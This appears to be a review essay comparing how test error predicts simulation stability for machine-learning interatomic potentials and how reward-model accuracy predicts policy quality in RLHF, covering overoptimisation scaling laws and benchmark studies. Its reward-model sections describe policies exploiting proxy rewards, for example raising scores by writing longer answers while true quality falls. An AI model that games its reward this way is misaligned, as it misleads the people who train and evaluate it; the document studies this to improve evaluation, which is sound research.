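On LiPS, potentials with lower force error tended to produce better simulations. Six of the nine potentials completed every run, and DimeNet averaged 48 of the 50 ps. The two clear failures were ForceNet, at 26 ps, and DeepPot-SE, at 4 ps. Both had fairly large force errors, and DeepPot-SE's was the largest of the nine. For the seven potentials that yielded a diffusivity, the rank correlation between force error and diffusivity error is about +0.9. GemNet-T, which had collapsed on water, had the lowest force error and the lowest diffusivity error.

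The short length of the LiPS runs cannot be the whole explanation, since five potentials failed on water in less than 50 ps on average and three of those five completed every LiPS run. Fu and colleagues note that motion in this solid is slower than in liquid water or flexible molecules. A simulation of it is probably less likely to reach an unfamiliar arrangement of atoms.

NequIP is also evidence that a potential can be both accurate and stable. It had the lowest force error on all four organic molecules and completed every run on them, although it was the slowest potential in those tests. On water, it was stable even when trained on only 1,000 structures.

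Within a single architecture, the evidence linking force error to stability is mixed. Fu and colleagues tested SchNet at different stages of training on salicylic acid. As its force error fell, its simulations stayed stable for longer, eventually lasting the full 300 ps, so poor training clearly can cause instability. But when they shortened the distance over which NequIP considers neighbouring atoms, its force error on water rose from 1.4 to 3.5 meV/Å and nothing else got noticeably worse. The simulations still ran for 500 ps, gave almost the same liquid structure, and were about twice as fast.

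### A semiconductor nanocluster in 2026

Most of the architectures in the 2022 benchmark have since been improved or replaced, so it matters whether the mismatch persists. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals* compares five architectures, including three that were among the original nine or are closely related to them, on a cadmium selenide cluster with chlorine atoms on its surface. Such clusters are hard to model because a large share of their atoms sit at surfaces, edges and corners, where the arrangement of neighbours varies widely.

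The reference data are 3,000 structures from a single 7.5 ps DFT simulation at 300 K, taken every 2.5 fs. The researchers grouped similar structures, picked 1,000 varied ones for training, and kept the other 2,000 for testing. Almost every test structure therefore lies within a few femtoseconds of a training structure. The simulation test lasted 1 ns, 133 times as long as the reference simulation.

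When a potential was unstable, the researchers tried to repair it with active learning, a loop that uses a model's uncertainty to choose new examples to label. They trained ten copies of each potential on different random splits of the data and ran a simulation with the most accurate one. They flagged any structure for which the copies' predictions of the energy or forces differed widely, or included a force far above any in the training data. They ran DFT on a varied selection of the flagged structures, added the results to the training set, and retrained all ten copies.

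| Potential | Force error (meV/Å) | Structures added | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro | 12 | 95 | still unstable |
| MACE | 24 | 34 | stable for 1 ns |
| NequIP | 28 | 0 | stable for 1 ns |
| PaiNN | 34 | 100 | still unstable |
| SchNet | 89 | repeated rounds | no improvement |

The force errors in the table are for the network size used in the simulations. Allegro's advantage did not depend on that choice, because its error stayed between 12 and 14 meV/Å at every size tested. Yet NequIP, with more than twice the error, was stable at once. Force error helped to identify the weakest potentials, since the two with the largest errors both failed, but it did not help in choosing among the other three, which is the choice a careful user would face.

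"Unstable" may not mean the same for every potential in this table. SchNet broke down after about 5 ps. The study gives no failure time for Allegro or PaiNN, and its main evidence against them is that their ten copies repeatedly disagreed by more than the allowed limit. This disagreement is a good reason to distrust a simulation, but it is weaker evidence of instability than a molecule breaking apart. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison covers only one cluster, one starting structure and one temperature. They also trained all five architectures with largely shared settings, which may have suited some better than others.

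The researchers expect that more varied training structures may hardly reduce the already low average error but will make the potentials behave better in sparsely sampled regions. Extra water data had the same effect on DeepPot-SE in 2022.

### Other recent benchmarks

*Benchmarking short-range machine learning potentials for atomistic simulations of metal/electrolyte interfaces* tests potentials for water on a gold surface. When trained on only 50 structures, an architecture called Deep Potential (DP) and a single-layer one called GRACE had similar test errors. In 100-ps simulations, two of three DP runs drifted far from their initial energy, while GRACE was much more stable, even over 1 ns. DP's energy surface was much rougher than GRACE's, meaning that the energy changed abruptly with small movements of the atoms. An average over test structures can miss such changes if they are narrow.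 In the same comparison, MACE had both the lowest test error and good stability.

The gold–water study also shows that a test error can mislead even when simulations are stable. Sodium ions in the water layer charge the metal surface, and the total number of ions in the simulated box determines the charge. In most of the study's potentials, each atom responds only to its surroundings within 6 to 10 Å, so the prediction for an atom may not account for distant ions. The researchers trained some potentials on boxes with one fixed number of ions and others on a mixture of boxes with zero to four. On a neutral surface, mixed training roughly doubled the energy error but raised the force error by only 10 to 20%. The water molecules in the resulting simulations were nevertheless wrongly oriented.

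Simulations of boxes with three sodium ions measured how the ions were split between two favoured positions near the surface. A twofold difference in concentration corresponds to a free-energy difference of 18 meV. The energy errors were much larger, at about 70 meV per structure for MACE trained on three-ion boxes and 300 meV for MACE trained on the mixture. Even so, the potentials trained on three-ion boxes gave broadly similar ion distributions, whereas those trained on the mixture disagreed strongly. An error shared by both positions cancels, which would explain how a potential with a 70 meV error can still get the balance roughly right. No DFT simulation is long enough to establish the true distribution, so agreement between potentials is the only evidence here.

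Potentials pretrained on very large datasets do better in at least one test. Eastman and colleagues tested how well 15 of them, trained on between about one million and 484 million structures, predicted energy differences between shapes of the same molecule. The average errors ranged from 0.53 to 3.73 kcal/mol, or about 23 to 162 meV. None of the 15 showed any sign of instability in the 100-ps simulation at 400 K described earlier, so the sevenfold range in error made no difference to stability there.

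This is encouraging, given that GemNet-T lasted 25 ps on water at a lower temperature. But Eastman and colleagues tested a single drug-like molecule in water, excluded potentials that predict forces directly, and acknowledge that problems might appear in longer runs or other systems. They also left force errors out of their comparison, because small differences between the DFT methods used for the training sets measurably affected those errors. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about the progress of pretrained potentials than about the usefulness of force error.

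In *MLIP Arena* (2025), Chiang, Kreiman and colleagues tested pretrained potentials for materials under much harsher conditions. They heated 120 random mixtures of atoms from 300 K to 3,000 K over 10 ps, and heated 80 of them while also raising the pressure to 500 gigapascals. By their lenient criterion, a simulation step was valid if the structure still existed and had a finite energy. Even so, ORBv2, which was the fastest potential they tested, could not sustain the highest pressures, and neither could many earlier potentials. High pressure forces atoms close together, and these potentials lacked an explicit term to push them apart.

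Accuracy on standard crystal tests was a poor predictor of such weaknesses. Many potentials that ranked highly on crystals did badly when Chiang and colleagues used them to calculate the energy of just two atoms at different distances. They suggest that errors in individual interactions cancel out in a crystal, where each atom has many neighbours. In simulations of burning hydrogen, where molecules break up and recombine, a potential's ability to produce the reaction was unrelated to its accuracy on crystals. Stability also depended on more than architecture. MatterSim was far more stable than the older M3GNet, which has the same architecture, presumably because of how MatterSim was trained.

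One test in *MLIP Arena* examines the feedback between a potential's predictions and the structures it is then evaluated on. Chiang and colleagues ran 5-ps simulations from training structures and measured how much the structures came to differ from a standard set of training data. With potentials that predict forces directly, the structures became steadily less like that data, and the energy drifted more as they did. Potentials that derive forces from an energy showed neither trend.

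### Test error after an energy-conservation check

Xiang Fu, who led the 2022 benchmark, later made the best available case for relying on test error. In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, Fu and colleagues argue that test error correlates better with the accuracy of predicted physical properties for potentials that pass an energy-conservation check.

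The check is a simulation without a thermostat. The total energy of an isolated system should then stay constant, apart from small fluctuations due to the finite time step. For the usual method of moving the atoms, a theorem limits the drift after time T to

|E(T) − E(0)| ≤ C·Δt² + C_N·Δtᴺ·T

where E is the total energy, Δt is the time step, and N is the highest order for which the derivatives of the learned energy are continuous and bounded. The first term is a fluctuation that does not grow with time. The second grows with the length of the simulation, but if the energy surface is smooth, N is large and the growth is negligible. (The bound holds for times up to Δt⁻ᴺ.) A potential can therefore fail the check either because its forces are not the gradient of any energy or because its energy surface has jumps, kinks or very steep changes.

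Fu and colleagues checked whether test error would reveal such faults. They trained versions of a new potential, eSEN, that differ in one design choice at a time, then ran 81 simulations of 100 ps on inorganic materials unlike the training data.

| Version of eSEN | Force error on materials (meV/Å) | Energy conserved? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.0 | yes |
| Different functions to represent distance | 44.8 | yes |
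| Forces predicted directly | 43.6 | no |
| Limited number of neighbours per atom | 44.1 | no |
| No smoothing where an atom leaves the neighbourhood | 44.7 | no |
| 512 functions to represent distance instead of 10 | 48.3 | no |

Because the versions share their data, size and training procedure, this is unusually clean evidence that the force error can miss a fault. The version with the lowest force error in the table failed the check, and one of the two that passed had a higher error than three that failed. One such fault comes from limiting the number of neighbours, which makes the energy jump whenever one atom displaces another from the list. These jumps barely affect the average force error, but a simulation crosses them repeatedly.

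Fu and colleagues compare potentials trained on the same materials dataset. Test error tracked success at identifying stable materials fairly well. For thermal conductivity and vibrational entropy, test error tracked accuracy more clearly among the potentials that conserve energy. Both properties depend on how the energy curves around a stable structure, so a rough energy surface would plausibly make the predictions inaccurate even if its average error were low.

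The older results on diffusivity fit this argument. In 2022, Fu and colleagues set a 100-ps minimum for water, which screened out the potentials that collapsed early. With 90,000 water structures, four potentials remained. Their force errors were 1.4, 5.9, 8.4 and 14.8 meV/Å, and their diffusivity errors rose in the same order: 0.18, 0.35, 1.97 and 2.26. With 10,000 structures, DeepPot-SE overtook NequIP, but the other two kept their ranks. The strong correlation on LiPS comes from a similarly screened group.

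However, the screening has to use the system of interest. GemNet-T conserved energy in a simulation of LiPS without a thermostat, but its simulation of water collapsed. Deriving forces from an energy is also not enough. Seven of the nine potentials in the 2022 benchmark do this, and among them the rank correlation between force error and stable time on water is about +0.5, so potentials with larger force errors tended to remain stable for longer. Energy conservation is not always necessary either. GemNet-dT failed to conserve energy on LiPS, but with a thermostat it produced the second most accurate diffusivity.

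A smooth, energy-conserving potential can still get a property wrong. The gold–water benchmark included a version of eSEN pretrained on about 8 million structures of solids in contact with liquids. It reproduced the neutral surface well, but on the charged surface it placed more sodium ions in the first layer of water than MACE trained for that charge did. The researchers attribute this to the mixture of surface charges in eSEN's training data.

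The counter-claim therefore holds only for potentials that have already passed a relevant simulation test. Test error can help to rank these potentials, but it cannot replace the test, because the energy-conservation check is itself a set of simulations. The evidence for the counter-claim also concerns properties of stable materials more than how long a simulation runs before it breaks down.

### What a completed run leaves open

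A completed run gives only weak evidence that longer runs will succeed. Suppose a potential collapses at random, on average once per nanosecond. It would complete a single 1-ns run 37% of the time, and a 100-ps run 90% of the time. NequIP's success on the cadmium selenide cluster rests on one 1-ns run. Simulations lasting tens of nanoseconds would need a collapse rate far lower than these tests can establish.

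Stable times also vary widely between runs. DeepPot-SE averages 247 ps on water with a standard deviation of 147 ps, and PaiNN averages 86 ps on ethanol with a standard deviation of 109 ps. These standard deviations measure variation between starting structures, not between separately trained copies of the same potential. The gold–water runs suggest that differences between trained copies matter too. Three DP potentials were trained on different samples of 50 structures, and their simulations started from different configurations. One simulation ran normally and two drifted.

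Whether a simulation counts as stable also depends on the rule used. A simulation that passes *MLIP Arena*'s finite-energy criterion could fail the 2022 bond-length rule, and one that passes the bond-length rule could fail the nanocluster study's limit on disagreement between copies.

Results also transfer poorly between systems. SchNet completed every run on LiPS but broke down within about 5 ps on cadmium selenide. DeepPot-SE, trained on a box of 64 water molecules, remained stable for 247 ps in a box of that size but for 19 ps in a box of 512. GemNet-dT had the lowest force error in the larger box but remained stable for 50 of the 150 ps, while NequIP completed every run with nearly twice the error.

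A simulation can also stay stable because the molecule explores too few of the shapes it should. In some of the alanine dipeptide runs that NequIP and GemNet-T completed, the molecule hardly visited a range of shapes that it takes in the reference simulation. No bond broke and no force became extreme, so these runs still counted as stable.

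## Reward-model experiments with a known judge

To test reward models the way Fu and colleagues tested potentials, researchers need to know the true reward of every policy produced during optimisation. Human judgements of hundreds of policies would cost too much, so researchers use a fixed model, the judge, in place of people and treat its scores as the true reward.

In most of these experiments, the judge also labels pairs of answers, and researchers train other reward models, called proxies, on the labels. They then optimise a policy against each proxy and use the judge to score the policy's answers at every stage.

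This design leaves out human error and drift. Gao and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their experiments, since real annotators sometimes choose answers that only appear to match what they want. Annotators also disagree with one another, and their standards can shift over time. The judge and the proxies often come from similar pretrained models, so they may make the same mistakes. The proxies would then look more robust than they would if people judged the answers.

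The judge is a learned model, and an optimised policy may produce answers on which the judge is unreliable. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a judge that agreed with 79% of held-out preferences inferred from Reddit votes on human-written stories. They point out that this does not establish the judge's reliability on stories written by an optimised policy. The "true reward" is therefore true only by definition, and these experiments can show only whether optimising a proxy raises the score given by the judge that supplied its labels.

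### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2022, using GPT-3 models that are small by current standards. Their judge had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion. The judge labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher, and the researchers held out a tenth of the pairs for testing. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

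The true reward first rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's true reward to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward R follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the true reward rises and β how soon it turns down. (The second formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

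For best-of-n, the formula predicts that the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and that the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it predicts a peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), with the gain gone at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. They then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10, and the formula extrapolated well.

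Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than the other method, both to raise the true reward and to lower it, so equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimisation in the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the learned reward rather than KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

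Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell steadily as the proxies grew. More labels also helped, but proxies of every size stayed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many distinct comparisons raised true reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

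These experiments also give some evidence that held-out error predicts robustness to optimisation. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same held-out loss would be equally robust, whatever combination of model size and data had produced it. Their results at n = 1,000 weakly supported this. However, the conditions were favourable, because all the proxies shared an architecture and a source of labels, and the test pairs came from the policy the researchers later optimised.

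A short argument shows why the true reward's fall needs a special kind of error. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with learned reward s, the average true reward is then

s · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

This always increases with s. Noise of this kind makes the learned reward rise more than the true reward, but it cannot make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. The fall then comes from errors concentrated in answers that the labels covered poorly, as in the worked example with rare bad answers.

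The formula for reinforcement learning also implies that if developers retrain the proxy on fresh labels k times during training, at equal distances, the final true reward rises by β·d·log k. This assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances add up. Fresh labels would reduce the damage that β describes and leave α unchanged. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the main result to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4's verdicts served as the true reward. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Larger reward models also helped at a much larger scale in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its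 score by writing longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept answer lengths much more stable and gave the best results on a chat benchmark.

The effect of policy size is less certain, because Gao and colleagues compared only two policies, of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) still cites this comparison as its evidence on policy size, along with a finding that a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimises less than a 1-billion-parameter one when trained directly on preference pairs.

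### How much improvement the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true reward of every possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. If a policy learns from M comparisons and has a KL divergence of at most K, its gain in true reward is at most

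σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The minimum includes K because a policy within KL divergence K of a starting policy chosen independently of the rewards can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). It includes the logarithm because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the largest of m normal draws exceeds the mean by roughly σ√(2 log m).

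Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this limit. They advise letting the permitted KL divergence grow in proportion to log(pM), because allowing less wastes information in the labels and allowing more risks overoptimisation. Returns on data diminish very quickly, since doubling the maximum gain would require raising the number of relevant answers to about the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

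Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter judge and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and recorded the peak true reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Results were similar with exponential tilting and with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the judge's noiseless verdicts. Because the noise was random, the noisy-label experiment tests the effect of careless annotators more than that of biased ones.

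The exact form is less certain than these figures suggest. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. The square root had a statistically clear advantage only for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. The researchers used no human preferences, and they computed the tilt by reweighting answers they had already sampled instead of training policies.

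The revision also covers only part of the 2022 result. Its limit levels off as optimisation continues, so it describes how high the true reward can go but not how far it then falls. The study therefore adds a theory of data to the formulas of Gao and colleagues but does not replace β, the constant that describes the decline. The experiments located each peak in true reward by consulting the judge, which a developer working with human preferences cannot do as easily.

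### Equal accuracy with unequal policies

Wen and colleagues tested directly whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. They made ten versions of a training set from about 105,000 preference pairs, randomly flipping a different share of the labels in each, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model on each version. Every reward model then served as the judge for the other nine, which were the proxies, giving 90 combinations of judge and proxy.

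The researchers arranged the flips so that two training sets disagree on a share of labels equal to the difference between their flip rates. Sets with 0% and 10% of labels flipped would disagree on 10% of labels, as would sets with 10% and 20% flipped. Many of the 90 combinations therefore have similar accuracy even though they involve different reward models.

They defined policy regret as the shortfall from the best true reward achievable at the same KL divergence, divided by the range between the best and worst achievable. Computing this requires the optimal policy, so they substituted a measurable ratio:

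(true reward of trained policy − true reward of starting policy) / (true reward of policy trained on the judge − true reward of starting policy)

They call this the normalised drop ratio, but their formula gives the share of the achievable gain that the policy keeps. A value of 1 means that the proxy worked as well as the judge, 0 means that the policy did not improve, and a negative value means that it got worse.

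Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench had a rank correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-n (n = 1,280) and 0.61 for PPO. Correlations of this size would help a developer discard poor reward models, so Wen and colleagues undersell the relationship when they call it weak. They are less helpful for choosing among good ones, because policies varied considerably among reward models of similar accuracy, and the most accurate proxy often failed to produce the best policy. The 90 combinations reuse the same ten reward models, so they are weaker evidence than 90 independent trials.

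If two reward models agree on 85% of pairs, each has an accuracy of 85% when the other is the judge. In the results that Wen and colleagues report, swapping the judge and proxy leaves the accuracy unchanged but changes the normalised drop ratio. Accuracy alone therefore cannot determine how much true reward a policy will gain, even for the same two reward models.

If a proxy's errors were independent normal noise, its accuracy would determine how much of the learned reward was real. The fraction would be

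sin²(π · (accuracy − ½))

which is one half at an accuracy of 75% and about 0.9 at 90%. Some of the measured combinations lay well away from this curve. When the reward model without flipped labels was the judge, the true reward hardly fell as best-of-n optimisation increased. When the reward model with 15% of its labels flipped was the judge, the true reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some of similar accuracy.

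*R-Align* (2026) reports a sharper contrast outside this artificial setting, with independent tests rather than a known judge as evidence of quality. The same 8-billion-parameter policy was trained with each of two reward models of comparable benchmark accuracy, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

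### How the choice of test answers matters

Developers could try to improve an accuracy test by drawing its answers from the model they are about to optimise. Wen and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B. The table gives the rank correlation between accuracy and the share of the gain that the policy kept.

| Source of the test answers | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's original answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |
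| Llama-3-8B, the optimised model | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Testing on the optimised model's own answers gave the highest correlation for PPO, by a small margin, and the lowest for best-of-n. The quality of the answers mattered more than which model wrote them. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n when the test compared middling answers with poor ones, and for PPO when it compared very good answers with middling ones. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO optimises more aggressively, so the policy soon produces answers that the judge scores highly, and the proxy must then distinguish between good answers. A test set needs to cover the answers that optimisation will reach, which may be better than the policy's initial answers.

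Testing more answers per prompt also helped. With five answers instead of two, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of answers, adding answers per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts. But ranking five answers takes more comparisons than ranking two, and when Wen and colleagues held the number of comparisons constant, the advantage disappeared for PPO.

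Replacing test prompts with paraphrases steadily weakened the correlation between accuracy and PPO results, but had less effect for best-of-n. Accuracy on mathematical prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on the same kind of prompt, but only 0.15 with PPO results.

Small differences among these correlations may not be meaningful. With the same reward models and no KL penalty, Wen and colleagues report a rank correlation for PPO of 0.61 in their main experiment and 0.48 in a later comparison of penalties. In that comparison, a moderate penalty raised the correlation to 0.67 but made the most accurate proxy less likely to produce the best policy.

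### When the more accurate reward model trains the worse policy

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claim that greater reward-model accuracy can be harmful. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, saved at many points in training so that their accuracy varied. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. Other reward models evaluated the results.

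In all three tasks and at all three sizes, the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models encourage overfitting, but they do not test this explanation separately. Since accuracy varied with the length of training, some other effect of longer training could also be responsible.

The evaluation is the weakest part of the study. The evaluators were only 70%, 78% and 71% accurate, within about a percentage point of the most accurate reward models used in training. They were fixed but had not produced the labels, so they were not strictly known judges. The policy that such an evaluator scores highest may not be the best one. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they used one dataset, small policies and a single reward-model architecture. At the time, the result gave reason to doubt that higher accuracy always helps,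 but it could not establish an ideal level of accuracy.

The 2026 study by Raychev and colleagues provides better evidence for a similar pattern. Its proxies are generative reward models, language models that write a verdict on two stories instead of scoring each one numerically. Some proxies give their verdict immediately, and others write out their reasoning first. At each training step, the policy writes two stories for a prompt, the proxy chooses one, and training makes the chosen story more probable relative to the other. A 32-billion-parameter judge, which also labelled the proxies' training data, rates the resulting policies.

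At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, proxies that reasoned before answering agreed with the judge more often on the fixed test set than proxies that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the immediate-answer proxies reached higher peak ratings. Partly trained reasoning proxies also sometimes produced better policies than later, more accurate versions of the same proxies, similar to what Chen and colleagues had reported.

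In one pair of runs, the more accurate proxy eventually produced the worse policy. Training raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning proxy from 60% to 83%. The policy optimised against the trained proxy peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501 after 460 steps. The policy optimised against the untrained proxy had a lower peak but was rated 542 at the same step. The trained proxy was still preferable for a developer who could stop optimisation at the peak, which requires an independent measure of the true reward.

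Raychev and colleagues are cautious about the cause. The two kinds of proxy differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The judge also answers immediately, which might have favoured proxies that do the same. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive overall. Proxy size had a more familiar effect. Larger immediate-answer proxies trained better policies, and this continued even when the proxies were larger than the policy itself.

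### Misleading rewards and flat rewards

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues (2025) show that the margins between scores, which accuracy ignores, matter for reinforcement learning. They define reward variance as the variance of the learned reward over the policy's current answers to a prompt. When it is low, the reward model scores all the policy's likely answers nearly the same, so training has little basis for favouring one over another. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound rises tenfold.

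Their main experiment used Pythia-2.8B as the policy and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the judge. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and used ArmoRM to label both. For comparison, they made a sixth proxy by compressing the judge's scores without changing their order, and they also trained a policy on the judge's scores directly. They put all rewards on a common scale before measuring the variance.

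| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% policy answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy, 75% policy answers | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| Proxy, 50% policy answers | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy, 25% policy answers | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| Proxy, no policy answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Judge's scores, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
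| Judge's scores | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The five trained proxies rank in nearly opposite orders in the two accuracy columns (rank correlation −0.9). The proxy that was most accurate on UltraFeedback was the least accurate on the policy's own answers, so a developer who tested only on UltraFeedback would choose it. Razin and colleagues found that proxies with this combination worked poorly for training a policy and tended to cause overoptimisation. Wen and colleagues had found little benefit from testing on the optimised model's own answers, probably because their reward models differed in label noise and not in the kind of answers they were trained on.

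After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. A simple average of accuracy and reward variance had the highest correlation, 0.94. The compressed scores ranked every pair correctly but improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate proxies did, and some proxies did better at first than the judge's own scores. The correlations cover only six proxies, one of which was deliberately made accurate and low in variance, so the negative correlation is partly a result of the design. Razin and colleagues say that its sign can change with the choice of reward models. The advantage of high variance was temporary, because with longer training the true reward under a proxy levelled off sooner and could fall.

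An accurate reward model can therefore fail in two ways. A misleading reward model gives high scores to bad answers that the policy can reach, so further training lowers the true reward. This resembles a simulation collapse, in which a potential's errors drive the atoms into arrangements that its training data covered badly. A flat reward model may rank every answer correctly but give them scores so close together that the policy barely changes. This does not harm the policy, and longer training can still improve it. Potentials have no close counterpart to this second failure. Halving every energy difference would halve every force and make a simulation behave as if its temperature had doubled, but the fault would show up immediately in the force error.

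In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying all the scores by a constant to counter flatness did not change the trends. In the exponential tilt, this scaling has the same effect as raising β, but training estimates the direction of improvement from a limited sample of answers, and larger scores also amplify the noise in that estimate. They also tried four public reward models on several policies. The one with the highest variance raised the learned reward most, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the greatest gain in true reward.

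Flatness does not affect best-of-n, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly is therefore always optimal for it. This helps explain why accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results in 2024 experiments. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that its accuracy scores strongly predict best-of-n performance, but that reinforcement learning results also depend on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same model family.

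## Whether reward-model benchmarks predict policy quality

Researchers built most of the reward models in those experiments specifically for the experiments. Developers more often choose among published reward models, using a benchmark that ranks them by accuracy on a fixed set of answers. Correlation studies test whether higher-ranked reward models also produce better policies.

### How a correlation study works

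Researchers score a group of reward models on the benchmark, then optimise the same starting policy against each one, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning. They measure the quality of the resulting policies, usually with a judge model, and compute the rank correlation between benchmark score and policy quality. A correlation near zero means that choosing a reward model by its benchmark score is about as good as choosing at random.

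Studies usually test few reward models, because each needs its own training runs. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) needed 156 runs to test 13 reward models on four small policies, with three runs per combination. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.56 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The threshold rises to 0.70 with nine models and 0.89 with six.

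The choice of starting policy also matters, because the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another. Shang and colleagues found that, of 13 reward models, InternLM2-1.8B produced the largest gain in true reward on a policy from the OLMo family and the smallest on the other three policies. When they used it to train the smaller of two Llama policies, a GPT model preferred the trained policy's answer to the original policy's in fewer than 1% of comparisons.

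This dependence limits how well any fixed ranking of reward models can predict policy quality, and a study can reveal the limit only if it uses more than one starting policy. The 13 reward models ranked similarly on the two Llama policies (rank correlation 0.78), but their rankings on OLMo and Qwen had a correlation of −0.22. If two rankings have a correlation of ρ, no third ranking can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both, so no fixed ranking can exceed 0.62 with both OLMo and Qwen.

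Whether a benchmark predicts policy quality also depends on the optimisation method. Best-of-n takes far less compute to study than training a policy, since researchers can sample one set of answers and score it with every reward model. It is also a milder test, because it limits how much more probable an overrated answer can become.

### Designing a benchmark around overoptimisation

Because existing benchmarks correlate weakly with the performance of optimised policies, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared several benchmark designs by how well their scores tracked the degree of overoptimisation. They used overoptimisation as the target because it reflects both the reward model's agreement with human preferences and the kind of learning signal it gives the policy.

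They draw three lessons for building a benchmark. The preferred and rejected answers should be as similar as possible except in correctness. The benchmark should test each reward model on many comparisons, across a wide range of good and bad answers. The answers should also come from a variety of language models, because a reward model in use has to score many kinds of answers.

The first lesson matters because, if the correct answers in a test are also longer or better formatted, a reward model can score well just by favouring length or formatting. The second fits the small benefit that Wen and colleagues found from testing more answers per prompt, and also results from *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark for counselling dialogue. Its two test formats ranked GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in opposite orders. On simple pairs, GPT-4o-mini identified the better reply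 84% of the time, against 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. When the better reply had to beat four others at once, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp led by 73% to 63%.

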